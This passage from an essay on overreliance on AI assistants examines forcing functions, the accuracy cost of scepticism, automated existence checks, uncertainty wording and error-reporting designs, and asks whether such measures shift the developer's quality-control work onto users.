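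The type of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI writing assistant that drew up a plan before writing a draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought that questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, so a developer who chose between the two types by asking users would pick the less effective one. Asking both types may have been no better than asking one, or even worse.

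Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of the recommendations on people's judgements. The measures did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

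### The cost in correct answers

Some of these measures also make people reject answers that are right. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, accuracy across all questions was almost the same with simple explanations (56%) as with forcing designs (57%). Since the forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt when it was right. With a quarter of the suggestions wrong, accuracy on the rest was roughly

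simple explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 0.72

forcing designs: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

The better the system, the more such a trade costs. In the logic task, highlighting uncertain words made people 18 percentage points less likely to follow bad advice and 14 points less likely to follow good advice. (The second drop was not statistically significant, so this is only an illustration.) If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the advice is right, highlighting loses more good advice than it blocks bad advice when

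0.14 × *q* > 0.18 × (1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above about 0.56. If the advice were right in 95% of 1,000 disagreements, people would reject 133 more right answers to avoid nine wrong ones. That is worth it only if following a wrong answer does about 15 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It might be for a question about what can replace table salt, but not for one about PowerPoint.

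Yazan and colleagues found a similar pattern without trying to make anyone more sceptical. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more accurate when it was wrong and less accurate when it was right. People who were more familiar with AI and chatbots were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and they were not significantly less accurate when it was right. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that knowing more about chatbots needn't mean doubting everything they write.

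So measures that give people evidence for judging an answer, such as quotations or links, seem to work better than measures that only make them hesitate. The disclaimer in the logic task is an exception, unless it succeeded by chance.

### Telling users that the system may be at fault

These experiments measured trust, accuracy or whether people accepted an answer, but not whom they blamed when the answer was wrong. Designs meant to reduce self-blame are therefore mostly untested proposals.

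One measure is to check automatically whether the things an assistant names exist. Ordinary software could look up a menu option in a list of the program's menus, or a legal citation in a database, before or after the assistant mentions it. If the software finds no match, it could display the message "This option doesn't seem to exist. The mistake is probably ours."

Take the novice from the earlier example, who gets a wrong instruction 10% of the time and slips up 40% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the AI was wrong is 0.22. Now suppose that every wrong instruction names an option that doesn't exist, and that the check flags 90% of these and 2% of correct instructions. (These numbers are also invented.) If an instruction fails and the check has flagged it,

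P(AI wrong) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.02) ≈ 0.93

and the novice should blame the AI. If the check has not flagged it,

P(AI wrong) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03

and the novice has even more reason to blame themselves than before. That is fair if the check covers every kind of error, but it won't. A citation check would pass a real case that doesn't support the argument, and a lawyer who saw a green tick might read the case less carefully. The message should therefore state exactly what the software checked, such as "This case exists, but we haven't checked what it decided."

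The assistant could also express doubt in its own words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. An answer that begins "I'm not sure your version has this option" might give a stuck novice a reason not to blame themselves, but this experiment, too, studied reliance rather than self-blame.

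Admissions of doubt help only if the system is less sure when it is wrong. The fact-checker built by Jain and colleagues did quite well in this respect. The 280 low-confidence sentences were 15% of the full set of 1,918, and they contained nearly half of the fact-checker's errors:

(280 × 0.395) / (1,918 × 0.123) ≈ 0.47

A warning on those sentences alone would be much more informative than a warning on everything. But it would still leave more than half the errors unmarked, and users might trust those errors more because they carry no warning. In the test of psychiatric triage, some chatbots rated their confidence as high for emergencies they had missed, which would mislead people in the same way.

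### Making errors easier to report

A report form can also avoid self-blame by not asking who was at fault. Novices who always blame themselves will never press a button labelled "Report an error", but they might press one labelled "This didn't work". If they press it after a tenth of the 460 failures in the earlier example, the developer gets 46 reports, about ten of which involve a wrong instruction. The other 36 might still show which instructions people find hard to follow.

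Parts of this proposal are already in use elsewhere. The button in the phishing study is a good model, because employees could report an email without proving it was dangerous. For a chatbot, one press could attach the conversation, the date and the model version to a report. The user could then add what happened when they tried the advice. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. Someone reporting bad advice about a headache may not want to share the rest of their medical history, so the form should let them review the conversation and delete parts of it before sending.

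Developers could also tell users what became of their reports. A message such as "You were right, that option doesn't exist" would correct a user who had blamed themselves and might make them quicker to suspect the system next time. Once a developer has grouped similar complaints, it could send one reply to everyone who made them. In the coding experiment, participants fixed more silent defects after they had seen their results, though practice may explain some of this, and their extra care after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. A reply could also backfire if it makes an error sound rare, because it may restore unwarranted trust in the system, as explanations did for the students looking for camouflaged soldiers.

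Finally, users could share the problems they find with each other. The Twitter users who tested the site's photo previews did this without a tool, but a chatbot could make it easier by telling someone who reports a missing menu option that 40 other people couldn't find it either. It would be better to show the count only after the user reports the problem, because otherwise people may copy each other's complaints and the developer will learn less from the total. The message also shouldn't present a high count as proof of an error.

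### Whether this shifts the developer's work to users

Under many of these measures, people who came for help end up doing unpaid quality control. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users each spent one extra minute a week checking answers, they would spend a total of 20 million hours a week, equal to the work of half a million full-time employees. A developer who stopped an AI from inventing one menu option could save thousands of people the trouble of looking for it.

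Organisations can also use warnings to avoid responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues note that the organisation that posts a disclaimer often advertises the same system as reliable, which discourages the checking that the disclaimer recommends. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

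The best reply is that users know things the developer can't. Only the man who ate bromide knew he wanted something to put on his food, and only the patient knows whether their neck is stiff. Testing before release can't show a developer whether an answer suits a particular person's purpose.

This reply justifies asking users about their circumstances, but not asking them to check facts that the developer could check. Whether a menu option or court case exists doesn't depend on the user. The developer still has to ask about the circumstances that matter, as the more accurate health chatbots did with their follow-up questions. Where possible, a developer should check that such things exist before the answer reaches the user, and save the user's attention for questions such as "Is this for eating?"
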